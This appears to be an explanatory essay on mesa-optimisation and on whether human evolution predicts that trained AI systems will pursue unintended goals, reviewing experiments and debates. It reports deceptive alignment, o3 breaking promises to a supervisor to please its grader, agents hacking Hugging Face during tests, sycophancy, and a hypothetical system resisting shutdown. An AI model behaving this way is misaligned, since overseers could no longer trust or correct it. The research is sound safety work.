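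Both calculations assume that genes keep having the same effects, which is doubtful when conditions change so quickly. World fertility fell by about one birth per woman between 1990 and 2024, roughly 20 times the change that the lower estimate predicts for a generation. For example, a variant that leads to more children because its carriers often forget to take contraceptive pills would lose much of its advantage if most people switched to implants.

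## How does the theory of mesa-optimisation explain proxy goals?

People who use contraception still pursue sex, food and status, although these now lead to fewer children than they once did. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues set out a general theory of how an outer process can produce an inner learner that pursues something other than the measure it was selected on. They wrote it to describe a possible danger in training neural networks, and used evolution as an illustration.

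### Two optimisers and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. The definition depends on how a system works, so producing a useful result isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

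When engineers train a neural network, a training algorithm searches for parameters that make the network perform well. The algorithm is the base optimiser, and the measure of performance it uses is the base objective. Most networks that label photographs don't search for anything when they run, but a network could learn to compare possible plans and choose the one that scores best. That network would be a mesa-optimiser, and the measure it used to compare plans would be its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it.

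The training algorithm scores only what the network does:

θ<sup>∗</sup> = arg max<sub>θ</sub> E[*O*<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)]

Here θ is the network's parameters, π<sub>θ</sub> is the behaviour they produce, *O*<sub>base</sub> is the base objective, and E is the average over the training situations. The mesa-objective affects the score only through the behaviour, so two networks that behave identically in training get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ.

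Suppose engineers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes, and every door happens to be red. A network that pursues doors and one that pursues red things will both do perfectly. If the engineers then build a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the first network will go to a door and the second to a box. Hubinger and colleagues call the first network robustly aligned. They call the second pseudo-aligned, because it does well in training on the base objective (here, reaching doors) while pursuing a different one. The second network can still navigate mazes well, which could make its mistake more harmful than simple incompetence.

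"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the task of making the base objective match what the engineers want. Rewarding the network for reaching doors when the engineers wanted it to find the exit would be a failure of outer alignment, even if the network pursued doors perfectly.

### Three kinds of pseudo-alignment

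In proxy alignment, a system pursues a goal that correlates with the base objective in training. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for clean floors, and it learns to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. In training, sweeping makes the floors clean. In a home where the robot can tip out the dust it has collected, it will do so to sweep again.

In approximate alignment, the robot pursues nearly the right objective but can't represent it exactly. Suppose the engineers' score depends on every gram of dust, but the robot's network can represent dust only to the nearest ten grams. The robot will usually clean the dirtier of two rooms first, but it will treat rooms with 6 and 14 grams as equal because both round to ten.

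In suboptimality alignment, a mesa-optimiser has the wrong objective but behaves well because of a mistake or limitation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists in its bag. Better information would therefore end the robot's good behaviour, whereas in the economic models of animal likings it helps an animal to choose well.

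### When is it worth building a network that searches?

A training algorithm can improve a network by tuning its responses in advance or by making it better at working out a response when it needs one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities left. The algorithm has *P* bits to spend, and the network will face *N* situations that each need completely different behaviour. Bits spent on tuned responses have to be shared among all *N* situations. A search procedure that supplies *x* bits costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, but the network can use all *x* in every situation. The total per situation is

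(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*,

and the model assumes that training finds the *x* that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and, as an arbitrary choice, *f*(*x*) = *x*². The best *x* is then *N*/2, unless that would take more than the 1,000 bits available.

| Number of situations, *N* | Total bits per situation without search | Best amount of search, *x* | Total bits per situation with search |
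|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 102.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

With ten situations, search raises the total by only 2.5%. With 100, search roughly triples the total, and the algorithm uses all its bits for search rather than tuned responses. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why plants, which can't plan, have to rely on simple responses, while animals with nervous systems can deal with situations that their ancestors never met.

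Using *x*² means that the first few bits of search require very few bits to produce, which may be unrealistic. Suppose any search at all requires an extra 500 bits. With ten situations, the best total with search falls to 52.5, below the 100 from tuned responses alone. With 100 situations, search still does better, with 22.4 against 10. The model's general conclusion still holds with a large starting requirement, but search becomes worthwhile only when situations are more varied.

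A search procedure that takes a lot of optimisation to build is also harder for training to find, because training algorithms usually improve a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be useless. Populations have the same difficulty when two mutations help only in combination. The model assumes that building a search procedure takes the same amount of optimisation however many situations there are, and that each situation needs its own behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

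Hubinger et al. expect several features of the task and training to affect whether a network learns to search. Noughts and crosses needs no search because a few rules are enough to play it perfectly. Storing every turn of a long maze takes a complicated network, but a short search procedure can solve any maze, so a preference for simple networks favours search. Memory also helps, because a network can store partial results and return to them. A penalty for slow computation discourages search.

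### Why would the goal be a proxy?

The first reason Hubinger and colleagues give is pre-computation. Over many trials, the base optimiser can favour learners with a built-in goal of pursuing things that usually lead to success. Those learners then don't have to work out what leads to success each time they act, unlike the imagined child with the stubbed toe.

For example, suppose a robot has time for 1,000 steps of reasoning before it acts. Working out how a plan affects the base objective takes 100 steps, while checking a proxy takes one. The robot can compare ten plans by the base objective or 1,000 by the proxy. If the plans' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten averages about 0.91 and the best of 1,000 averages about 0.999. Suppose that when the proxy is misleading, the chosen plan is worth nothing. The robot still does better with the proxy if the proxy misleads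 in fewer than about 9% of cases.

Pre-computation therefore favours a proxy that is reliable enough in the training environment. Penalising slow computation makes a network less likely to learn to search, but if it learns to search anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue a proxy.

The second reason is compression. Some goals take less information to specify than others, especially if they refer to things a learner can sense. An animal's goal of eating sweet things can use its sense of taste. A goal of spreading its genes can't draw on any sense, so it would need an inborn model of DNA, and the genome has limited room for one. There are also many more proxies than base objectives, so at least one proxy is likely to be simpler than the base objective.

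Compression applies less directly to modern AI systems, because training sets a network's parameters without passing them through anything as small as a genome. A language model is also trained on much text about how engineers train and test language models. It could learn from that text what its base objective is, while early humans had no such source. That removes one obstacle to pursuing the base objective but also gives the model a new proxy, the process that assigns its scores.

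Hubinger and colleagues add that proxies may develop before the intended goal. A robot with a goal about dust on the floor needs to predict how its actions affect dust. If it is to pursue what its owners want from a clean house, it also needs to know how dust affects them. An algorithm that improves the network step by step will probably first develop the goal that needs fewer parts.

### The button and the lamp

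Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective rewards only the light. A network that pursues button presses and a network that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can, so they behave the same way.

The training environment contains enough information to tell the two goals apart. The reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, so an observer who looked at the timing could tell that the reward is for lighting the lamp. But an algorithm that compares how much reward the networks earn will find no difference. Similarly, selection could not favour either of two mayfly variants that both found water every time.

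Engineers could separate these goals by adding training sessions in which the button is broken and the light switch works. A network that kept pressing the button would then lose reward. But the engineers have to think of the right test, and a network may have many other possible goals that the new sessions don't separate.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this result to distinguish goal misspecification, in which engineers reward the wrong thing, from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal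 from a correct reward. The CoinRun agent's mistake was misgeneralisation, because it earned its reward only by collecting the coin.

An agent that does badly in a new level may lack the skills for it, so to show misgeneralisation, researchers have to check that the agent is competently pursuing a different goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this check in a game where a simulated mouse collects keys and opens chests. In the levels that distinguish the goal of collecting keys from that of opening chests, the mouse can reach at most three chests, so it has no use for more than three keys. Agents that scored badly still collected keys, which suggests that they had kept their skills and were giving too much weight to keys.

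Biologists rarely know everything that shaped a wild animal's preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the whole training history of 108 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Of these, 96 went through a second stage of training with a red or black goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including shapes and a colour that the agents had never seen as goals.

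Training had never required the agents to choose between objects in this way, so their choices could have been erratic. Instead, most agents behaved as if they ranked the objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>).

If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

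The agents' training history affected these rankings. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, much as rats learn little about a new cue when another already predicts food. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change which features an agent preferred.

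These results support the claim that reward alone doesn't determine which goal a system learns. They also fit the idea that early goals matter, but the researchers chose what came first, so the experiment doesn't show that proxies naturally develop before the base objective. A consistent ranking also doesn't require search. If an agent's visual system responds most strongly to crosses and the agent steers towards whatever it detects most strongly, it will consistently prefer crosses without comparing plans. The CoinRun agent could likewise have learned a habit of running to the right.

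### Models that follow the grader

A language model can learn about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training. If the grader rewards what the engineers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the engineers' goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished between the two by changing what models believed about the grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

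Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

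| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise about as often as the 87% in the table before it read any documents, so the documents mainly changed its behaviour when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the unaltered early version. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents encouraged honesty in general by mentioning it so often. That would affect the separate percentages more than the difference between the copies, because both sets of documents discussed honesty.

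The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents described conflicts that didn't involve the grader, o3's behaviour changed much less. In a separate test, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

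This proxy is harder to remove than the goal of pressing a button. A broken button exposes a network whose goal doesn't involve the lamp. A model that correctly predicts the grader will earn high reward in every training situation, so adding more varied situations doesn't expose it. It may behave differently only when no grader is present or when the grader makes mistakes.

The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused these models to act differently, at least in the coding tasks tested. It doesn't show why they followed the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another goal, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues warned of an extreme form of the second case, which they called deceptive alignment, where a misaligned system behaves well in training because it has learned to appear aligned. A simple learned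 tendency to do whatever the grader likes could also explain the results, without any search through plans.

The research non-profit METR investigated how OpenAI agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face during security tests. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack became part of the agents' effort to learn about the scoring system.

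### Selection through imperfect tests

Engineers also choose between whole models, and often build the next model from one that did well on tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats this as a form of natural selection. In the simulation, each model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment score, which affects how well the model does on tests, and a true value, which represents the good or harm the belief would do. Models that do better on the tests leave more copies in the next generation, while true value has no direct effect. A belief counts as deceptive if it helps the model on the tests but does harm.

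In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start depends on ρ, the correlation between alignment score and true value:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive if the tests are unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), and about 10% are even at a correlation of 0.8. Selection raised the average share to about 35% when ρ was 0, because it removed beliefs that did badly on the tests whether or not they did harm. When ρ was 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. The final test results were similar across this range, so an evaluator who looked only at them couldn't have told whether the models were harmless.

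In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 31.8% of the final population. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the final figure also counts beliefs from the neutral cluster that help on tests while doing a little harm. There are probably some of these, since the neutral cluster is centred close to zero.

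Better tests helped, but not always when researchers would expect. Repeatedly changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value by 0.060. Steadily improving the link between test results and true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models also did worse on the tests. Combining both measures with mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with new ones, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, but test results didn't clearly change. Eicher compared this combination only with the basic version, so it isn't clear whether all three parts were necessary.

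The simulation illustrates selection on behaviour, but it isn't evidence about how common deceptive models are. Its models' beliefs are pairs of numbers, and the models don't learn, plan or try to deceive anyone. The models can accumulate harmful beliefs without containing a mesa-optimiser.

### Evidence of search inside a network

To find out whether a network is a mesa-optimiser, researchers have to examine how it chooses its actions. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Planning therefore helps, and every level needs a different plan.

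Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network trained by reinforcement learning without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game. They found activity inside the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

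The network might contain a prediction of its future moves that has no effect on what it does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by changing the plans inside a similar network. They first trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity where it would move and where it would push each box. The network often started with a flawed plan and later revised it, and its plans improved when the researchers made it wait before moving.

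Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route, so they altered its internal activity to represent a plan for the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with about 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. It pushed a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with about 4% to 32% after random changes. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but say that nobody knows whether networks in general learn to plan.

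Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in the Sokoban network. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes its last few steps, which allows another path to form. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the stored activity in the 59 channels that represent paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of this difference.

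Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist. The network they studied clearly searches for plans, but it is less clear that it represents an objective explicitly, as the definition of a mesa-optimiser requires. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet the network's path channels don't record the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

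This difference from the training reward is harmless in Sokoban, where the network still pushes boxes to targets. The Sokoban studies therefore provide good evidence of internal search but little evidence of a dangerous proxy. Evidence of proxy-driven behaviour comes from the CoinRun and o3 studies, which don't establish internal search. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the much larger models behind modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

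## What can evolution tell us about the goals of trained AI systems?

Experiments on trained networks mostly involve games, mazes and coding tasks. Some researchers worry more about future systems that would far surpass human abilities and that nobody can test yet. To predict what goals such systems would have, they often turn to human evolution, the only case so far in which an optimising process has produced a species that can do science.

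### The argument in steps

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gave a well-known version of the argument. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured apes whose genes spread, and this gave them an appetite for food and sex.
2. The apes could not have eaten for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes.
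3. Their human descendants can, but people still eat because food tastes good, and they invented condoms.
4. AI training also selects for outward performance, so it may produce systems that want something that merely went along with reward.
5. Once such systems become much more capable, they will pursue what they want in ways that training never tested.

Soares also explains why a system's goals wouldn't improve along with its abilities. A system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks. A woman who misjudges the depth of a river may drown whether she is crossing it to visit her children or to paint the far bank, but she can't learn from any fact about the river which of the two to want. Soares expects a system's good behaviour to break down when its abilities extend far beyond its training, a point he calls the "sharp left turn".

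He imagines a company that trains an AI system to let operators remove it from games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that the problem was easy. After the sharp left turn, the system's reasoning still works, but it now resists shutdown because it could not pursue its goals if it were off.

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so selection could produce an urge to hide nuts long before any squirrel could understand winter. The urge is useful but crude, and in a few studies squirrels lost over 70% of the nuts they hid. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that people have silenced.

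Yudkowsky and Soares think that flattery by some language models has a similar origin. If users give high ratings to answers that please them, the ratings fit the goal of winning the user's approval as well as they fit the goal of helping the user. A model that has learned to seek approval may flatter someone whose delusions it ought to challenge.

The gap between a proxy and the original measure can also grow. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented foods such as Oreos. Feeding trials suggest that taste only partly explains why people overeat, but new technology has clearly changed what the same appetite leads them to eat.

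*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, discusses a different argument, in which AI systems themselves undergo natural selection and acquire drives such as self-preservation. Soares uses evolution only as an example of what an outer process can do to an inner learner, so his argument doesn't require AI systems to undergo natural selection.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the argument, which most critics of the analogy accept, is that a process that selects for one result can produce a learner that pursues another. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet many people use contraception. Similarly, the CoinRun agent was rewarded in training for reaching a coin, but ran past the coin when it was moved.

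The strong form is that very capable AI systems will probably want something other than what their developers intended, and that the result will be disastrous. This requires at least four things: training produces the wrong goals, developers fail to correct them, the difference from the intended goals matters a great deal, and the systems have enough power to act on those goals. If each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%.

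Human evolution is mainly evidence about whether trained AI systems will develop the wrong goals. A Lawfare review of the book calls its central claim unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI system the intended goals or whether a system with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity.

### Did selection ever have a target?

Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), objects to the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, and 60% of their colour alleles are pale. He breeds all 36 moths that have two pale alleles, 36 of the 48 that have one, and 8 of the 16 that have none. In the next generation, 67.5% of the alleles are pale. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, a pale allele leaves 45 copies on average and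 a dark one leaves 32.5. These averages are the alleles' fitnesses, but they only measure how strongly the breeder selected for paleness.

Natural selection can favour different traits at different times. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when pollution fell. Sotala argues that selection favoured many human desires at different times, including desires for sex and for children, and that people still have them. He cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants. If developers consistently reward an AI system for one thing, Sotala would expect its goals to be more stable than ours.

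One reader answered by citing AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. The best tactics changed as its opponents improved, but training always rewarded winning. Similarly, the best colour for a moth changed, but the moths that left more offspring always became more common. Sotala replied that AlphaGo's reward always pushed it towards winning positions, while selection gave people a mixture of motives that help reproduction in different ways. Both points can be true. Soares's argument depends only on a consistent rule for which variants spread and a learner whose motives don't refer to that rule.

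Another reader pointed out, as Donald Symons did, that hardly any men try to have hundreds of children by donating sperm. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection could not have favoured a wish to use them. His answer explains the men's behaviour, but it also supports Soares's claim that old motives don't automatically extend to new ways of having descendants.

Sotala argues more convincingly that human motives have stayed recognisable. People in ancient times would have understood the wish to end a disease or explore the moon. He thinks we would generally be happy with an AI system whose goals carried over to new conditions that well. But an abstract motive can lead to actions that nobody has seen before. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but until recently neither could lead anyone to eradicate smallpox. Developers might therefore identify a system's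 motive correctly and still not foresee what it would do.

### Does humanity's success count against the argument?

Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), judges evolution by its results, and calculates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by other species, perhaps dinosaurs or relatives of the elephant.

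The lack of ruins is weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, no other species on Earth has built a technological civilisation, so there were no other cases that could have failed. Cannell also acknowledges that we wouldn't be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had become too intelligent to reproduce.

His critics reply that fitness is relative, so a large total population doesn't show success. TekhneMakre, a commenter on the post, pointed out that selection would eliminate a gene that helped the whole species but made its carriers reproduce slightly less than their rivals. By this standard, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are failing, however many humans there are.

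The critics are right about selection, but Cannell answers that his comparison doesn't depend on the exact measure, because human intelligence hasn't led to anything like extinction on any reasonable one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mismatch in goals must end in disaster. People wanted food, safety and living children, and once they learned to farm and prevent disease, these desires led to billions of descendants.

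A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue in which Cannell defended his post, asked about a harder case, in which a single superintelligent system cares about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having descendants. Cannell compared this to a medieval person who suddenly takes over the world by magic. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that the world would then do reasonably well by evolution's measure, and said that such odds would mean a high risk of catastrophe with AI. He is more hopeful because he expects many systems to share power, so that their different selfish aims partly cancel out. So his optimism depends on a forecast about AI as well as on human history.

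### Genomes, brains and breeders

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human case gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities. Selection changes only the genome, so what an animal learns is lost when it dies, unless others have picked it up. Human progress became much faster once culture could preserve what people learned. AI training already preserves what a network learns in its parameters, so a later system could not make a similar jump by starting to keep learning that was previously lost.

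Pope also doubts that goals would go wrong in the same way. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* discusses Yudkowsky's example of ice cream, which our ancestors never ate. Selection therefore could not act against liking it too much, but developers can penalise an AI system when it does something they dislike. AI systems also encounter human values in their training data, whereas early humans never encountered the idea of genetic fitness.

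Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training differs from selection, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, everything selection accumulated had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Training calculates how each of a network's billions of parameters affects its predictions. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 1,000 times as much as the genome.

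Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, and that genes for caring about honesty were a simpler way to make people seem trustworthy. A large network has room for many separate conversational habits, so it can learn to sound like a friend without caring about anyone. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that empathy began as a way for our ancestors to predict one another by using their own brains as models, whereas a language model has no human brain to start from.

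This account of honesty and empathy is plausible but speculative, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. The simulated cheetah still ran normally after Shuvaev and colleagues compressed its network, which gives the account a little support. More capacity allows a network to represent the intended goal exactly, but doesn't ensure that training will find that goal rather than another that earns the same reward.

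Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks AI training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. In a discussion of CuriousApe11's *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023), he argued that evolution mostly designs the brain's learning algorithm. In this comparison, the genome corresponds to the engineers' code and reward function, and a person's life to training. Brains and neural networks both start with partly random connections and adjust them in small steps as they learn to predict events and gain rewards.

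On this comparison, mistakes can be much easier to correct. A rat that has learned to visit a shed for grain will stop going soon after the grain runs out, without waiting for selection to change its species. But learners can still come to value things other than the original reward. A child who first reads for praise may come to love books and read when nobody is there to praise her. The comparison therefore still supports the weak form of the argument but makes the strong form harder to infer.

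In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. People who watch and correct a system as it learns can stop bad habits from developing, but if it learns alone for long periods, they may discover its goals too late. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, but suggests some approaches that might work.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to animal breeders. Breeders decide which traits they want and can change their choices in each generation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that careful breeding for friendliness might keep working until animals were far more capable than humans are now. But breeders judge by behaviour, so a breeder who keeps the puppies that are gentle while she watches may produce dogs that are gentle only when watched.

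### Do researchers still need the analogy?

In January 2026 a critic argued that AI researchers should stop using evolution as evidence because they now have trained systems to study. The critic thinks broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little direct evidence about AI. Similarly, someone estimating casualties in a coming war could start from the average of all past wars, but that average would hardly matter once they knew which countries would fight and with what weapons.

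The critic also argues that a goal is harder to instil through a genome than through training. A genome would have to specify an abstract goal so reliably that nearly every adult pursued it, whatever their upbringing. This may be impossible for a genome of human size, even though a brain with that goal is possible. The critic compares selection to developers who could choose only a network's general design and its learning settings. They would probably fail to give it the right goal, but real developers can adjust the network itself.

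One reader replied that gradient descent has no goals either, so evolution's lack of them doesn't set it apart. Another said that human evolution is one example among several and that the underlying argument never depended on it. The argument is that a network may have reached a low training error in many different ways, so developers can't tell from that error how it will behave outside training.

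That reply preserves the weak form of the argument by making it depend less on evolution. The critic accepts that a process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for. The remaining dispute is about how often this happens with current methods, and experiments on networks are much better evidence about that than human history is.

### How AI training differs from natural selection

| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
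|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which genomes are common | The parameters of a network |
| Horizon | Any delay, as long as both rival variants survive | Usually up to the moment of grading |
| Data access | Births and deaths | Large amounts of text, then ratings and test results |
| Possible proxies | Mostly things an animal can sense | Anything the model can represent, including its grader |
| Correction | Further selection | Developers can inspect the model, change the reward and retrain it |

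Developers' ability to correct mistakes weakens the argument most. They can stop a training run, go back to a saved version and reward something else, whereas natural selection had no way to detect that people had invented condoms and return to an earlier stage to change their desires. Developers can also test a model in thousands of artificial situations before anyone uses it. Soares concedes that this foresight gives people a better chance than selection had, but he thinks current proposals fail to use it well.

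Developers can correct a fault only if they notice it. Inspecting a model's internals could help when it behaves well for the wrong reasons, but the detailed studies of planning inside networks involve a box-pushing puzzle. Finding the route that a small network plans is much easier than finding out what goals a large language model has, if it has any.

Better data access also weakens the argument, although by less than the size of the training data might suggest. If a model predicts the next word fragment from 100,000 equally likely ones, the answer provides about 16.6 bits of information. Real text is more predictable, so the figure is usually lower, but the model receives an answer for every fragment. When developers later grade a long piece of work as a pass or a fail, the grade provides at most one bit. Reward can therefore provide very little information about which goal the developers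 meant, just as a count of offspring provides little about which of an animal's actions helped.

The shorter horizon of training strengthens the argument in one way. Suppose a model writes a program that passes every test today but lets thieves into a bank two years later. Training will already have rewarded the program, and to correct this, developers would have to discover the flaw, trace it to the model and change the training. Selection, by contrast, would still act against a gene that reduced its carriers' reproduction after a similar delay. But the short horizon may make some dangerous plans less likely, because short tasks give a model less direct reason to acquire goals about the distant future.

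Natural selection also had far more chances to fail. Over hundreds of millions of years, countless animals with rewards poorly matched to reproductive success died, and life on Earth continued. If a very powerful AI system could do irreversible damage, its developers would have to get its goals right without first learning from a failure on that scale. The risk of irreversible damage makes the wrong goals more serious, but no more likely to arise.

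A language model's knowledge of its own training mainly changes how that training could go wrong. A model can learn what people want before developers start rewarding it for completing tasks, so it could acquire the intended goal without first needing a crude proxy. But knowing about a goal doesn't make a learner adopt it. People who understand fitness rarely pursue it, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model needn't get drunk to predict what drunk people say. A model that understands training can also pursue its grader's approval, as the late version of o3 seemed to do.

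### How much can one history show?

Every animal species is an example of selection producing learners that pursue proxies, which is strong evidence that this can happen. But the examples aren't independent, because animals share ancestors and the same kind of genome. Only humans have come to understand fitness, so there is just one example of what happens to inherited desires once a species understands it.

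Even one case can be good evidence if it is much more likely under one view than under another. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views of optimising processes. On the first, powerful learners end up with unintended goals 90% of the time, and on the second, 10% of the time. A single fair test that produced unintended goals would raise their confidence in the first view from 50% to 90%.

But human evolution may not be a fair test of the two views. If a genome can hardly ever specify a wish for descendants, people would have ended up with other goals whichever view was right about AI. Suppose the chance of that outcome was 95% on the first view and 90% on the second. Observing it would then raise confidence in the first view from 50% to only about 51%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the dispute about genomes matters more than the dispute about whether humans count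 as a success. Selection could not give early humans any concept of genes, so the human case is much closer to this second calculation than to the first.

The comparison between evolution and AI is hard to check if people use it only to predict disaster. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* looks for other parallels, such as the arms races between people who attack AI models and people who defend them. If these parallels led to correct predictions, that would show that natural selection and AI training have something in common, but not that the goals of organisms and AI systems fail in the same way.

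Human history is therefore a good reason to test whether an AI system's goals match what its training rewarded. But it gives little guidance on how likely a mismatch is in a particular system, and even less on whether a mismatch would be catastrophic.

### Observations that would favour each side

The strong form would be more convincing if more capable models changed their behaviour more when they believed nobody was grading them. o3 was increasingly influenced by what it thought the grader preferred, which is a warning of this kind, but the result comes from one training run that included no safety training. Similar results from several companies' models, after serious attempts to correct the problem, would be much stronger evidence. So would a fault that disappeared from the tests after retraining but kept returning in new situations.

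Optimists would have a better case if developers could use a model's training history to predict its choices in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young did this with some success for simple agents in mazes. Developers would need to write down such predictions before testing far more capable models, and the predictions would have to stay accurate as the models improved. Developers would also need to show that retraining had changed what a model pursued and hadn't just taught it to recognise the test.

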